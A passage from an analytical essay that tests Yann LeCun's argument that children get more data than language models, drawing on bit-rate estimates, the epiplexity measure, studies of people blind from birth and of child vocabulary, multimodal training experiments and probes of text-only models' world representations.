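| Both optic nerves, upper limit (Zheng and Meister) | 200 million | $1.4\times10^{15}$ |
| Both optic nerves, scaled up from guinea pigs (Koch and colleagues) | 17.5 million | $1.3\times10^{14}$ |
| Both optic nerves (LeCun, current version) | 16 million | $1.15\times10^{14}$ |
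| High-quality streamed video (Caltech Magazine) | 8 million | $5.8\times10^{13}$ |
| Low-quality video file (assumed rate) | 1 million | $7.2\times10^{12}$ |
| Input to the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | $7.2\times10^{10}$ |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | $7.2\times10^{7}$ |
| **Training text, raw** | – | $0.9\times10^{14}$ |
| **Training text, compressed** | – | $1.4\times10^{13}$ |

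The child's experience is the same in every row, but the number of bytes the child is counted as receiving ranges from less than a millionth of the number in the raw text to about 250 times that number.

Comparing the child's visual data with compressed text supports LeCun's argument more strongly than his own comparison does. It is also fairer, because the rate that Koch and colleagues measured already excludes noise and some of the short-term regularities in each cell's signal. By this comparison, the child receives about nine times as much data as the text contains, before subtracting any overlap between the cells' signals. But the compressed text has twice as many bytes as the low-quality video file. Choosing between these comparisons requires knowing which bits a learner can use, and a count of bits doesn't show that.

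### What the 10 bits per second measure

The figure for behaviour comes from tasks like typing. A good typist produces two words, or ten characters, per second, and English has an entropy of about one bit per character, which gives 10 bits per second. The figure measures how much uncertainty the person removes about the outcome. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder doesn't. Because the figure measures output and choice, a child who watches a cup fall off a table produces no bits, but may have learned something about cups.

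Zheng and Meister think the limit applies to intake too. Their evidence comes partly from contests in which people memorise something before acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. The cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 12 bits per second. The fastest person to memorise a shuffled pack of cards took in 18 bits per second. The rates for a few everyday tasks are higher, such as 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, but all are far below a megabit per second. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed information at about this speed for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

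They also discuss whether the brain might take in far more without the person noticing. Their test case is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to suit. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and Zheng and Meister put the information in that change at

$$\log_2\frac{180}{40} \approx 2\ \text{bits}$$

This estimates how much the kittens ended up knowing, which can be far less than the input they needed to learn it. Suppose someone wants to know how often a bent coin lands heads, to within about a thousandth. The answer is only about ten bits long, but finding it takes around 250,000 tosses. Contests are also limited as evidence about learning, because they test exact recall, and a child can learn how cups fall without remembering any particular cup.

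The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious intake could in principle get around the limit, but they know of no convincing account of how.

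The bandwidth argument isn't much stronger if they are wrong about this. Meister told The Transmitter that he thinks of the brain as sifting the billion or so bits that arrive every second. As long as a learner discards most of what it receives, the amount it receives is a poor measure of how much it learns, whether the brain keeps ten bits per second or ten thousand.

### Why entropy doesn't work either

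Counting entropy instead of raw bits corrects for repetition, so a wall that looks the same in a thousand frames counts only once. But data can have high entropy without containing anything to learn.

Randomly shuffling the pixels of a 256 by 256 pixel photograph of a cat produces an order that can take as many as 954,000 bits to describe. A collection of photographs, each shuffled differently, therefore has far more entropy than the originals, but the only thing anyone could learn about cats from it is their colours. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses shuffled animal pictures as an example of data with a great deal of information and almost no structure.

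Koch and colleagues measured how many bits per second retinal cells sent while the retina viewed natural motion. The rate was lower than other experiments had found for white noise, which is random flicker. Yet a child can learn more about the world by looking out of a window than by watching static on a television, so the number of bits doesn't measure how much can be learned.

Entropy also doesn't measure how hard the regularities in data are to find. A pseudorandom number generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. The sequence has no more entropy than the seed, since anyone with unlimited computing time could work out the seed and predict the rest. But if the generator is good, no program can distinguish the sequence from coin tosses in a reasonable time, so in practice there is nothing in it to learn.

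Entropy can also understate how much can be learned. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Shannon's information theory and later theories of program length both suggest that it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the learning program are short. But Finzi and colleagues point out that what the trained network learned takes megabytes to store, and that the network plays better than any person.

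### LeCun's reply about redundancy

LeCun replies to the objection that much of the video a child sees is repetitive. In the version Le copied out, he grants that video is more redundant than text but says "redundancy is precisely what you need for Self-Supervised Learning to work well".

A model can learn to predict a hidden part of its data only if the rest contains information about it, that is, only if the data is redundant. A record of fair coin tosses has no redundancy, so a model trained on it learns nothing. In a video of a cyclist riding behind a van and coming out on the other side, the first half makes the second half predictable, and a model that learns to use this has learned something about cyclists and vans. In the interview with Manyika that the American Academy of Arts & Sciences published, LeCun said the whole idea of the method was that a system trained by prediction can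 understand the "underlying structure" of its data. According to TeamDay's summary of another interview, language models are huge because they have to memorise isolated facts, whereas a model trained on video can learn general things about physics and causes.

The principle is sound and older than the current dispute. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, the neuroscientist Horace Barlow distinguished redundancy that is easy to discover, such as some symbols being more common than others, from hidden redundancy, which can be very hard to discover and can be "a source of important knowledge about the environment".

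An hour-long video of a wall is almost entirely redundant, and there is nothing more to learn from it after the first second. Much of the redundancy in ordinary video is like this, because most of what is in view is still there a twenty-fifth of a second later. So more redundancy isn't always better. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) proposes a theory in which learners do best with an intermediate amount, because too little leaves no structure to find and too much makes the parts of the data nearly copies of one another.

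In his reply, LeCun also concedes that the raw bit count doesn't make his argument by itself. The $10^{14}$ bytes include filmed walls, noise in the nerves and the cyclist behind the van, and he values only the regularities a model can learn from. He is therefore claiming that video contains more of these regularities than text does, at least about the physical world, and that a machine can find them. That may well be true, but the number of raw bytes isn't evidence for it. Text is redundant too. At three bytes per token, a model that needs only 3.7 bits per token has removed about 85 percent of the raw bits. And if redundancy were enough to make learning work well, video should be easier to learn from than text, but LeCun told Manyika that self-supervised learning from video is "much harder than from text".

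### How epiplexity separates structure from noise

Comparing text with video requires a measure that counts the cyclist but not the wall or the noise. Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". A dataset can be sent as a message in two parts. The first is a program that assigns probabilities to possible data, and the second supplies whatever the program couldn't predict. A longer program shortens the whole message only if it removes more bits from the second part than it adds to the first. Epiplexity is the length of the program in the shortest such message.

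In symbols, let $X$ be the data, $|P|$ the length of a program in bits, and $\mathcal{P}_T$ the set of programs that run within a time limit $T$. The best program is

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

Epiplexity is $S_T(X) = |P^*|$. Time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, is the expected length of the second part and measures the remaining randomness.

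A thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten take about 470 bits to record, once the receiver knows the odds. Stating the odds takes perhaps ten more. The epiplexity is therefore about ten bits, plus a little for the rest of the program, and the other 470 bits are randomness. A sequence that just alternates between heads and tails has almost no epiplexity either, because a very short program reproduces all of it. For data to have high epiplexity, it must have regularities that take a long program to describe and that save more bits than the program takes up.

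The time limit is there because learners have limited computing power. Without it, the best program for predicting video might be a simulation of the universe from the laws of physics, which would be short but far too slow to run. A learner that can't run the simulation needs a much longer program that models things like cups, cyclists and weather. Epiplexity therefore depends on the learner as well as the data.

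Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They trained networks to predict how a random row of 64 cells would look after 48 steps under each of three rules. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, and the network learned it almost at once. Rule 30 produces rows that look random, and the network made no progress. Rule 54 produces shapes that travel and collide, and the network kept improving slowly throughout training. Only the Rule 54 data had high epiplexity, although the three datasets contain the same number of raw bits and the rules are about equally short.

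In another experiment with Rule 54, Finzi and colleagues trained networks that could work through the intermediate steps. With enough computing power, such a network suddenly did better than one that had to produce the answer directly. The measured epiplexity also dropped, probably because the network had learned the simple rule and no longer needed information about the shapes.

A learner can even acquire skills that were not used to produce the data. Finzi and colleagues quote Sutskever's example of a detective novel, whose author may have chosen the murderer first and so never had to work out who it was. Their experiment used random tables of the odds that each of eight symbols would follow another. A simple program generated sequences by looking up these odds, and a network saw each sequence and only part of its table. To predict well, the network had to look up the odds it could see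 and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. It learned to do both, and epiplexity was higher than when the network saw the whole table or none of it.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information each absorbs. Their simpler method uses the loss curve, which shows how the penalty for wrong predictions falls during training. If $Z_i$ is the $i$-th piece of training data, $P_i$ the network just before it sees that piece and $P_M$ the finished network, the estimate is

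$$|P| \approx \sum_i\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right)$$

This is the area under the loss curve and above its final level. Suppose the loss starts at 10 bits per token, falls steadily to 4 over the first million tokens and then stays there. The area is a triangle of $\tfrac12 \times 6 \times 10^6$, or 3 million bits, so the network has absorbed about 375 kilobytes of structure. The area is large only when the loss declines over many tokens. It is small for random data, because the curve is flat, and for trivial data, because the curve drops at once.

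The loss-curve method depends on an argument that Finzi and colleagues admit is not rigorous. They also use a stricter method, which trains a second network on data generated by the first and counts the bits needed to describe that training. The loss curve usually gives an estimate several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

### Text, chess, images and video

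Finzi and colleagues applied the stricter method to web pages, chess games and small pictures (the CIFAR-5M dataset). They used the same amount of computation for each, with networks of up to 160 million parameters. The web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by the chess games and then the pictures. The pictures contained the most information in total, but over 99 percent of it was random, such as the exact values of individual pixels.

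To estimate the results at a much larger scale, they used published scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. They assumed $10^{12}$ tokens of each kind of data and $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, about as many as Meta used to train Llama 3 70B. Language again had the most epiplexity. Video had less epiplexity and less randomness than images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames are so similar.

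These results are strong evidence against using raw bits to measure what can be learned, since the data with the most information had the least structure. They also count against the simplest version of LeCun's reply, because the redundancy between video frames was associated with less structure per token. But they support his long-standing claim that most of the detail in pixels is unpredictable and that models shouldn't waste effort on it, since 99 percent of the information in one dataset was random. If he is right about that, he shouldn't count the unpredictable bits in favour of vision when he compares a child with a language model.

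Images had markedly higher epiplexity when the networks predicted codes from a learned codebook, which stand for small patches of a picture, than when they predicted pixels. This is probably because the codes let the networks concentrate on larger patterns. Re-encoding a picture can't add information about the scene, so part of the low score for images must come from how they were encoded. The score therefore doesn't show that text contains more structure than video in general. JEPA drops even more detail than a codebook does, but it assigns no probabilities to the data, so the loss-curve method can't be applied to it directly.

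The large-scale estimates also compare equal numbers of tokens, and much more video exists than text. Finzi and colleagues derive from the scaling laws that, when computing power is not a limit, epiplexity grows in proportion to $D^{1-\beta}$, where $D$ is the number of tokens and $\beta$ describes how quickly the loss falls with more data. If $\beta$ were 0.5, a collection 10,000 times as large would contain 100 times as much structure. Video could therefore have less structure per token than text and still have more in total. This is the best remaining form of LeCun's argument from supply, but it requires enough computing power to train on all that video.

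Epiplexity also doesn't show whether the structure is useful for a given task. Chess games had the second-highest epiplexity, but learning from them wouldn't teach a robot to clear a table. Some of text's lead may come from the isolated facts that LeCun complains about. If a date takes 20 bits to store and saves 20 bits each time it comes up, storing it reduces the total number of bits from the second mention on. The date then counts as structure, just as a law of physics would. Finzi and colleagues don't separate such facts from more general knowledge.

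There is some evidence that higher epiplexity goes with more useful learning. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the position first. Both formats contain the same amount of Shannon information, but it is easy to work out the position from the moves and much harder to predict the moves from the position. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity, except when computing power was very limited. After some further training, the networks trained on that format were as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging who was ahead. In another comparison, a method of choosing training text that led to better results on seven language tasks also selected text with higher epiplexity.

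These estimates are all for particular kinds of neural network, and a child is a different kind of learner. A brain with useful built-in assumptions about objects might find structure in a film where a network finds mostly noise. Working out how much of children's knowledge of the world comes through their eyes requires experiments on people, including people blind from birth.

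## What blind people and young children show

LeCun's calculation counts only the data that reach a child's brain through the optic nerves. By that count, a four-year-old who was born blind has received no data. Yet blind people cook, find their way around and know what happens to a dropped glass. If vision supplied most of a person's world model, people blind from birth should lack much of it. Psychologists have looked for gaps mainly in blind people's knowledge of how things look, where the gaps should be widest.

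### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow, but might suppose that yellow was a texture. In the 1980s, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli, who used "look" to mean exploring with her hands. When someone told her to look up, she raised her hands. But she knew that sighted people look differently. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) reports that blind children understand that a person can look without seeing. At four, Kelli knew that only eyes can detect colours, and that milk is white and grass is green.

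Kim and colleagues tested 20 adults blind from birth, 20 sighted adults in the laboratory and another 35 online. In one task, people sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, skin texture or colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put the two in the same pile, then correlated the groups' results (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). They also scored how easily sighted people put each feature into words. The score is high if people need few words and choose the same ones.

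| Feature | How easily sighted people describe it | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Blind people did worst on the colour of animals, although colour is the easiest feature to describe. If they learned about animals by remembering what sighted people say, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers without hearing anyone mention them. Colour is much harder to infer, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

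The blind participants' answers fit this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape from the other two, 65 percent of the sighted people chose the parrot, but 63 percent of the blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind people thought that hippos had fur, as most land mammals do. Inference sometimes worked better than looking. More than half of the blind people correctly said that sharks have scales. Three quarters of the sighted people said that sharks have skin, because the scales are too fine to see easily.

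Blind people knew less about individual animals than about kinds of animal. Blind and sighted people both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only sighted people consistently ranked bears above cows. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports a similar pattern for birds. Blind and sighted people disagreed more about how similar two birds are than about how similar two places are, although the blind people's brains had the usual specialised responses to living things.

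Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University, which ran the animal study, later asked blind and sighted people about the colours of everyday things. Trott describes two of the questions in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*. One asked for a common colour of an object, and the other asked how likely two of those objects, picked at random, were to be the same colour. Blind people agreed less on the first question, but on the second they gave much the same answers as sighted people, for similar reasons. Both groups thought two fire engines were more likely to match than two pairs of trousers. Some blind people said that polar bears are black so that they absorb heat in the cold. They were wrong about the fur, though polar bears do have black skin, and their reasoning makes sense.

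Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The estimates of a separate sighted group had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of individual sighted people and 0.59 with those of individual blind people. Both groups gave higher estimates for objects whose colours serve the object's purpose, such as a fairy tale book, than for objects like an instruction manual. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention". A text-only version of GPT-4 gave similar answers, correlating at about 0.5 with individuals in either group, but its estimate for scrapbooking tape was far too high.

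Colour is a good test of what language can teach, because people can't touch or hear it. In these studies, blind people had learned why things have the colours they do, but had missed many individual facts. Hauptman and colleagues cite a result in which only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, although every sighted participant did. (They did better in an older experiment, which *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes. Most of the blind people in it named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but they didn't use colour to sort them.)

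This is evidence against the strongest form of the thinness argument, because people seldom explain why a manual has fewer colours than a book of fairy tales, and blind people worked it out from other things they had learned. GPT-4 also does well on the individual facts that blind people miss. It answers "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, probably because it has read about both many times. Hauptman and colleagues caution that such a model might rely on remembered text, whereas people use a theory of why things look as they do.

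### Touch, hearing and movement

LeCun could reply that blind people still get plenty of sensory data from touching things, hearing them and moving around. That reply would fit what he has said about the senses. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he concluded from his calculation that people learn mostly by observing the real world and interacting with it, and the heading of his 2025 slide refers to "sensory inputs", not to vision.

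There is some evidence that touch fills in for sight. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, researchers asked blind and sighted people to act out words without speaking. Blind people produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but just as many for objects that they do. Blind children also experience physics directly, for example when they drop a cup. Blind people therefore don't show that a machine could learn physics from text alone, so their example doesn't refute LeCun's conclusion.

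His calculation fits this evidence less well. By the figures in the forum post that counted photoreceptor signals, touch and hearing together give a blind person only about 3 percent as much data as a sighted person gets. If raw bytes determined how much people could learn, blind people would know far less about the world than they do. Someone could avoid this result by counting vision at the optic nerve, where LeCun allows 2 megabytes per second, and touch at the skin, where the forum post's figure comes to about 5 megabytes per second. But then touch would supply more data than vision, so there would be no reason to base the argument on vision.

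LeCun could more easily defend the claim that a learner needs some rich connection to the world, whether through the eyes or the hands. That claim is plausible and fits the evidence from blind people, but it gives less support to learning from video first. A blind child learns about objects by acting on them and feeling what happens, which a model trained only on video can't do.

### How few words children hear

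Children also learn language from far fewer words than machines do. Frank (2023) estimates in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, or 6 to 60 million by age five. A 20-year-old who has read two or three books a week for years might have taken in 400 million words. Newer recordings give similar numbers. For *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) put microphones and cameras in family homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, for most of each child's first 1,000 days. The transcripts for eight of the children contain 6 to 27 million words each.

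The gap has grown with the size of training sets. Frank estimated it at three to five orders of magnitude, based on models trained on about a trillion tokens. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens gets about 22.5 trillion words, 375,000 times as many as even the most talked-to five-year-old has heard.

Children get few words but a great deal of sensory data, which Frank considers one possible explanation for how they learn from so much less language than models do. Seeing a dog while someone says "dog" connects the word to something. Evolution may also have given babies some knowledge of objects and people, or brains that acquire it quickly. Another possible explanation is that children learn from conversations in which adults simplify what they say and respond to the child, whereas a language model's training text was written for someone else. Frank adds that part of the gap may come from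 the tests, because researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard ones.

Another possibility is that children learn efficiently because they choose what to look at and what to try. Richard Held and Alan Hein showed how much this can matter in a 1963 experiment with kittens. They raised the kittens in the dark except for sessions in pairs on a small carousel. One kitten walked, which turned the carousel, and the other rode in a basket past the same striped walls. The kittens that walked learned to judge depth and the ones that rode didn't, although both had seen nearly the same things.

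The psychologist Chen Yu studies how babies direct their own learning. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes his laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, an apartment with nearly 30 cameras. Babies and their parents wear eye trackers while they play there, so Yu can see what each of them is looking at.

Studying blind children helps estimate how much of the gap vision could close. In 2024, Erin Campbell, Robin Casillas and Elika Bergelson compared the vocabularies of 40 blind children with those of thousands of sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, with a lot of variation, but knew much the same kinds of words. At Frank's highest rate, a child hears about 6 million words in half a year. For early vocabulary, sight therefore seems to make about as much difference as hearing a few million more words, while the gap between children and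 models is trillions of words. Touch may partly compensate for blind children's lack of vision, but this result makes it hard to believe that vision accounts for most of the difference between children and models.

### Adding pictures to small amounts of text

Researchers have also tested the inference directly by training models, with and without pictures, on about as much language as a child hears. In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) used between 64,000 and 32 million words of web image captions. Some models learned from the captions alone, some from the captions and the images, and others from the images with one word at a time instead of sentences.

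With very little data, models trained on pictures and single words did better than text-only models at judging how closely two words are related and at predicting features, such as that elephants are large. With the most data, the text-only models did as well or better. The picture-and-word models were also worse at identifying the kind of relation between two words, such as being opposites. Giving a model both pictures and full captions brought little or no improvement over captions alone. Zhuang and colleagues say that pictures helped only when the dataset was small even compared with what a child receives.

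In *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input*, Amariucai and Warstadt (2024) trained eight models and tested their grammar and general language understanding. Each model was trained on either 10 million or 100 million words from Wikipedia, along with zero, 40,000, 400,000 or 4 million images. Earlier researchers had usually taken a finished language model and trained it further on captions, which can make it forget more complicated language. Amariucai and Warstadt avoided this by training on text and images together from the start.

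| Training data | Grammar score | Understanding score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 64.0 | 65.5 |
| 10 million words and 4 million images | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| 100 million words | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| 100 million words and 4 million images | 70.9 | 69.1 |

Training on ten times as much text raised the scores by 5 to 7 points. Adding four million images raised them by about half a point or less with the smaller amount of text, and lowered them slightly with the larger amount. Amariucai and Warstadt only had the resources to train each model once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

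They had entered the models in BabyLM, a competition to build the best language model from no more than 100 million words. In 2024, the organisers added a category for models that also learn from images, and no entry in it beat the models the organisers had supplied as a starting point.

These results are fairly strong evidence that pictures don't help current models make up for a shortage of text. They are weaker evidence about children, who may be much better at connecting what they see with what they hear. They also have little bearing on LeCun's main concern. A model could learn a great deal about cups from four million photographs without getting any better at subject-verb agreement. Photographs also don't show motion, such as an object falling.

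### Learning from a baby's own recordings

A camera on a baby's head records something closer to what the baby sees. Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and two colleagues at New York University used 61 hours of video from a boy called Sam, who wore a head camera for about an hour twice a week between the ages of six months and two years, roughly 1 percent of his waking time. Portside reports that they trained a neural network on frames from the video and transcripts of what people said to him, about 250,000 words in all. The network learned to represent a frame and the words spoken at that moment similarly, and to represent mismatched frames and words differently.

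In the test, the network had to choose which of four pictures matched a word, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. With frames from Sam's own videos, it chose correctly 62 percent of the time, but with photographs of objects it had not seen before, only 35 percent of the time. So it had learned what Sam's ball looked like much better than what balls look like in general. The network learned from still frames and was tested on naming objects, so the result doesn't show whether it knew that a ball rolls.

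Scientific American took the study as evidence that children don't need built-in assumptions to learn word meanings quickly. That seems right for a few dozen common nouns. The result also shows that a learner can get something useful from very little video, which fits LeCun's view that a child's visual experience is rich. But 61 hours is less than half a percent of his 16,000 hours, so the result gives no reason to think a child needs them all.

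Raviv and colleagues had far more recordings, between 1,900 and 6,600 hours of speech for each child, and used only the sound. Their program first learned to divide speech into units of 20 milliseconds, and then to predict the next unit. The researchers counted a sequence, such as the sounds of "banana", as learned when the program could reliably predict it. The program went through each child's recordings day by day, in order, and repeated some earlier speech at the end of every day, much as the brain is thought to do during sleep. It learned thousands of words, at about the same pace as the child whose recordings it used.

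According to *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026), a Russian news report on the study's publication in *Science*, the program learned far fewer words when the researchers left out some of the recordings or the repetition. Children may therefore learn more from the words they hear by going over them again, which does not depend on vision. But the program learned only what words sound like, not what they mean, such as that a banana is something to eat. Raviv and colleagues also replaced the noisy recordings with clean computer-generated speech, which made the task easier than a baby's.

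The BabyView project released 493 hours of video from head cameras worn by children between six months and five years old. Models trained on more of this video were better at recognising objects and judging depth, but they still did worse than models trained on pictures that people had selected.

Projections of what a network could learn from a whole childhood of video vary enormously. In 2021 Emin Orhan, one of Vong's co-authors, estimated that the methods of the time would need about a million years of visual experience to recognise objects as well as people do. Two years later, he estimated that 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years, would be enough if the network and the resolution of the video grew along with the number of hours. That is close to the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake. The later estimate is an extrapolation, because the largest network he had trained had seen only 5,000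 hours. The test was also limited to recognising what is in a photograph, which a network could do without being able to predict what would happen if someone pushed a cup off a table.

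## What models trained on text alone have learned about the physical world

One way to test what a text-only model knows about the physical world is to ask it what would happen if someone pushed a cup. LeCun suggested such a question in an earlier appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast, in January 2022, when he described putting an object on a table and then pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object will move too, but LeCun said he believed "there's no text in the world" that explains this. He concluded that a model trained on text would never learn it, not even "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is".

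### The object on the table

LeCun was wrong about what text contains. A common physics exercise puts a box on the bed of a truck and asks how quickly the truck can speed up before the box slides. If the box has mass $m$ and the truck accelerates at $a$, the box needs a force of $ma$ to keep up. Friction can supply at most $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ depends on the two surfaces and $g$ is 9.8 m/s². The box therefore moves with the truck as long as

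$$a \le \mu g$$

If $\mu$ is 0.4, the limit is 3.9 m/s². Replacing the truck with a table gives LeCun's example, and also covers the case where someone jerks the table and leaves the object behind. People have little reason to write "things on a table move when you push the table", but they do write physics exercises and stories about pulling a tablecloth out from under the plates.

OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months after the interview. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, wrote that GPT-4 "obviously does it with ease", though he gave no test results. He also overstated LeCun's prediction, describing it as a claim that such models would be unable to reason about physical interactions at all. Current chatbots answer the table question correctly and usually mention friction. That refutes LeCun's claim about the table, but it is weak evidence that they know the many physical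 facts nobody has thought to ask about.

LeCun has replied that a model can learn such answers from text about the example. He had put the answer into words in his own interview, and people went on to discuss it. However, OpenAI said that the vast majority of GPT-4's pre-training data dated from before the end of September 2021, about four months before the interview. Later training could have included the example, so the dates make his explanation less likely but don't rule it out. LeCun also concedes part of his original claim by giving this explanation. If a model can learn this piece of physics by reading about it, how much more it can learn depends on how much other physics people have written down or implied.

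A better test is to change the example. A model that had only memorised one sentence about tables should have trouble with a cat asleep on a rug that someone drags across the room, or a full bowl of soup on a tray.

GPT-4 didn't change LeCun's mind. Business Insider's *Chatbots like ChatGPT aren't as smart as dogs or cats yet* (2023) reports that he said in June of that year that such systems are limited because they learn only from text. On the Big Technology Podcast in 2025, he said that developers train language models to "regurgitate or retrieve", and that the models can't find new solutions to new problems. That general claim has not held up, since AI systems have found proofs that nobody had written down. His physical example, much like the water bottle he had asked Fridman to imagine, was a cube that looks the same after a 90-degree turn around a vertical axis. A text-only model could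 work that out from the fact that a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so a correct answer would not show that the model had pictured anything.

Today's leading models also train on images, so their success doesn't directly test whether text is enough. Most of the clearest evidence therefore comes from older or smaller models trained only on text. When one of these weaker models fails, though, the text may still contain information that a stronger model would find.

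### What a probe can show

A correct answer doesn't reveal how the model arrived at it, so researchers also look inside. While a model processes a word, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations. In the largest version of Llama 2, a text-only model that Meta released in 2023, the list has 8,192 numbers. A probe, like the one Andreas and co-workers used for the beakers, tries to read one fact off the list. A linear probe for the latitude of a city multiplies each activation $h_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

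$$\text{latitude} \approx b + \sum_i w_i h_i$$

The researchers record the model's activations for thousands of city names, fit a probe (a set of weights that predicts latitude from the activations), and test it on cities left out of the fitting. This test is essential because a probe with 8,192 weights could fit a few thousand cities perfectly even if the activations were random.

If the probe works on new cities, the activations contain information about latitude in a form that is easy to extract. That doesn't prove that the model worked anything out, because the names themselves may contain clues. For example, a city whose name starts with "San" is more likely to be in California than in Norway. It also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers can change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer, and check whether the model's output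 changes to match. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that the probe can't read.

### Board states, places and dates

The best-known probing experiment is the Othello experiment that Spiegel warned against generalising from. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on 20 million randomly generated games. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 percent. A probe of the network then classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for an untrained network.

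Li, Hopkins and colleagues also altered the activations to flip a piece in the network's internal representation of the board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for some boards that could never occur in a real game. This showed that the network was using the represented board state to predict moves, which a successful probe alone could not have shown.

Their successful probe was nonlinear, and linear ones were wrong for more than 20 percent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The first linear probes had looked for whether a piece was black or white, but the network keeps track of whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe trained to distinguish "mine" from "theirs" was right more than 99 percent of the time.

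Gurnee and Tegmark (*Language Models Represent Space and Time*, 2023) looked for real places and dates in Llama 2, which had learned from ordinary text. They trained linear probes to predict coordinates and dates from the model's internal activations. They scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that a probe accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average. For the largest Llama 2, the probes reached 0.91 for the coordinates of places around the world, 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died and 0.36 for locations within New York City.

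An $R^2$ of 0.91 means the typical error is about 30 percent of the standard deviation of the data. If the longitudes of the places had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, the probe would typically be off by 21 degrees, the difference in longitude between London and Warsaw. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries or regions while fitting the probe, it tended to put the missing places in the right direction but not the right position.

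These results count against the idea that models learn only rules about word order. They provide less evidence of how much world modelling the network does itself because, as the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues points out, simple counts of which words appear together already contain a rough map. People also often write down coordinates, distances and dates, so geography is an easy subject for a text-only model. Success at it is little evidence of how well the model handles everyday physical events such as soup spilling.

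### Colours, sounds and movements

Sensory qualities are a harder test, because text has to make up for experience the model has never had. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the arrangement of colour words in text-only models of the time with how similar the colours look to people. The two matched better than chance, and the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

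Later models did much better, and not only on colour. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to rate how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations are. The ratings correlated with people's in all six modalities. The ratings alone were enough to reconstruct the colour wheel, where violet sits next to red, and the pitch spiral, where notes an octave apart are close together. GPT-4 had also been trained on images, but this gave it no particular advantage on the visual judgments.

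Similarity ratings show that a model has learned how sensations relate to each other. They don't show that it could pick out a red cup, but this limitation is more relevant to Harnad's question about what words mean than to LeCun's question about how much there is to learn.

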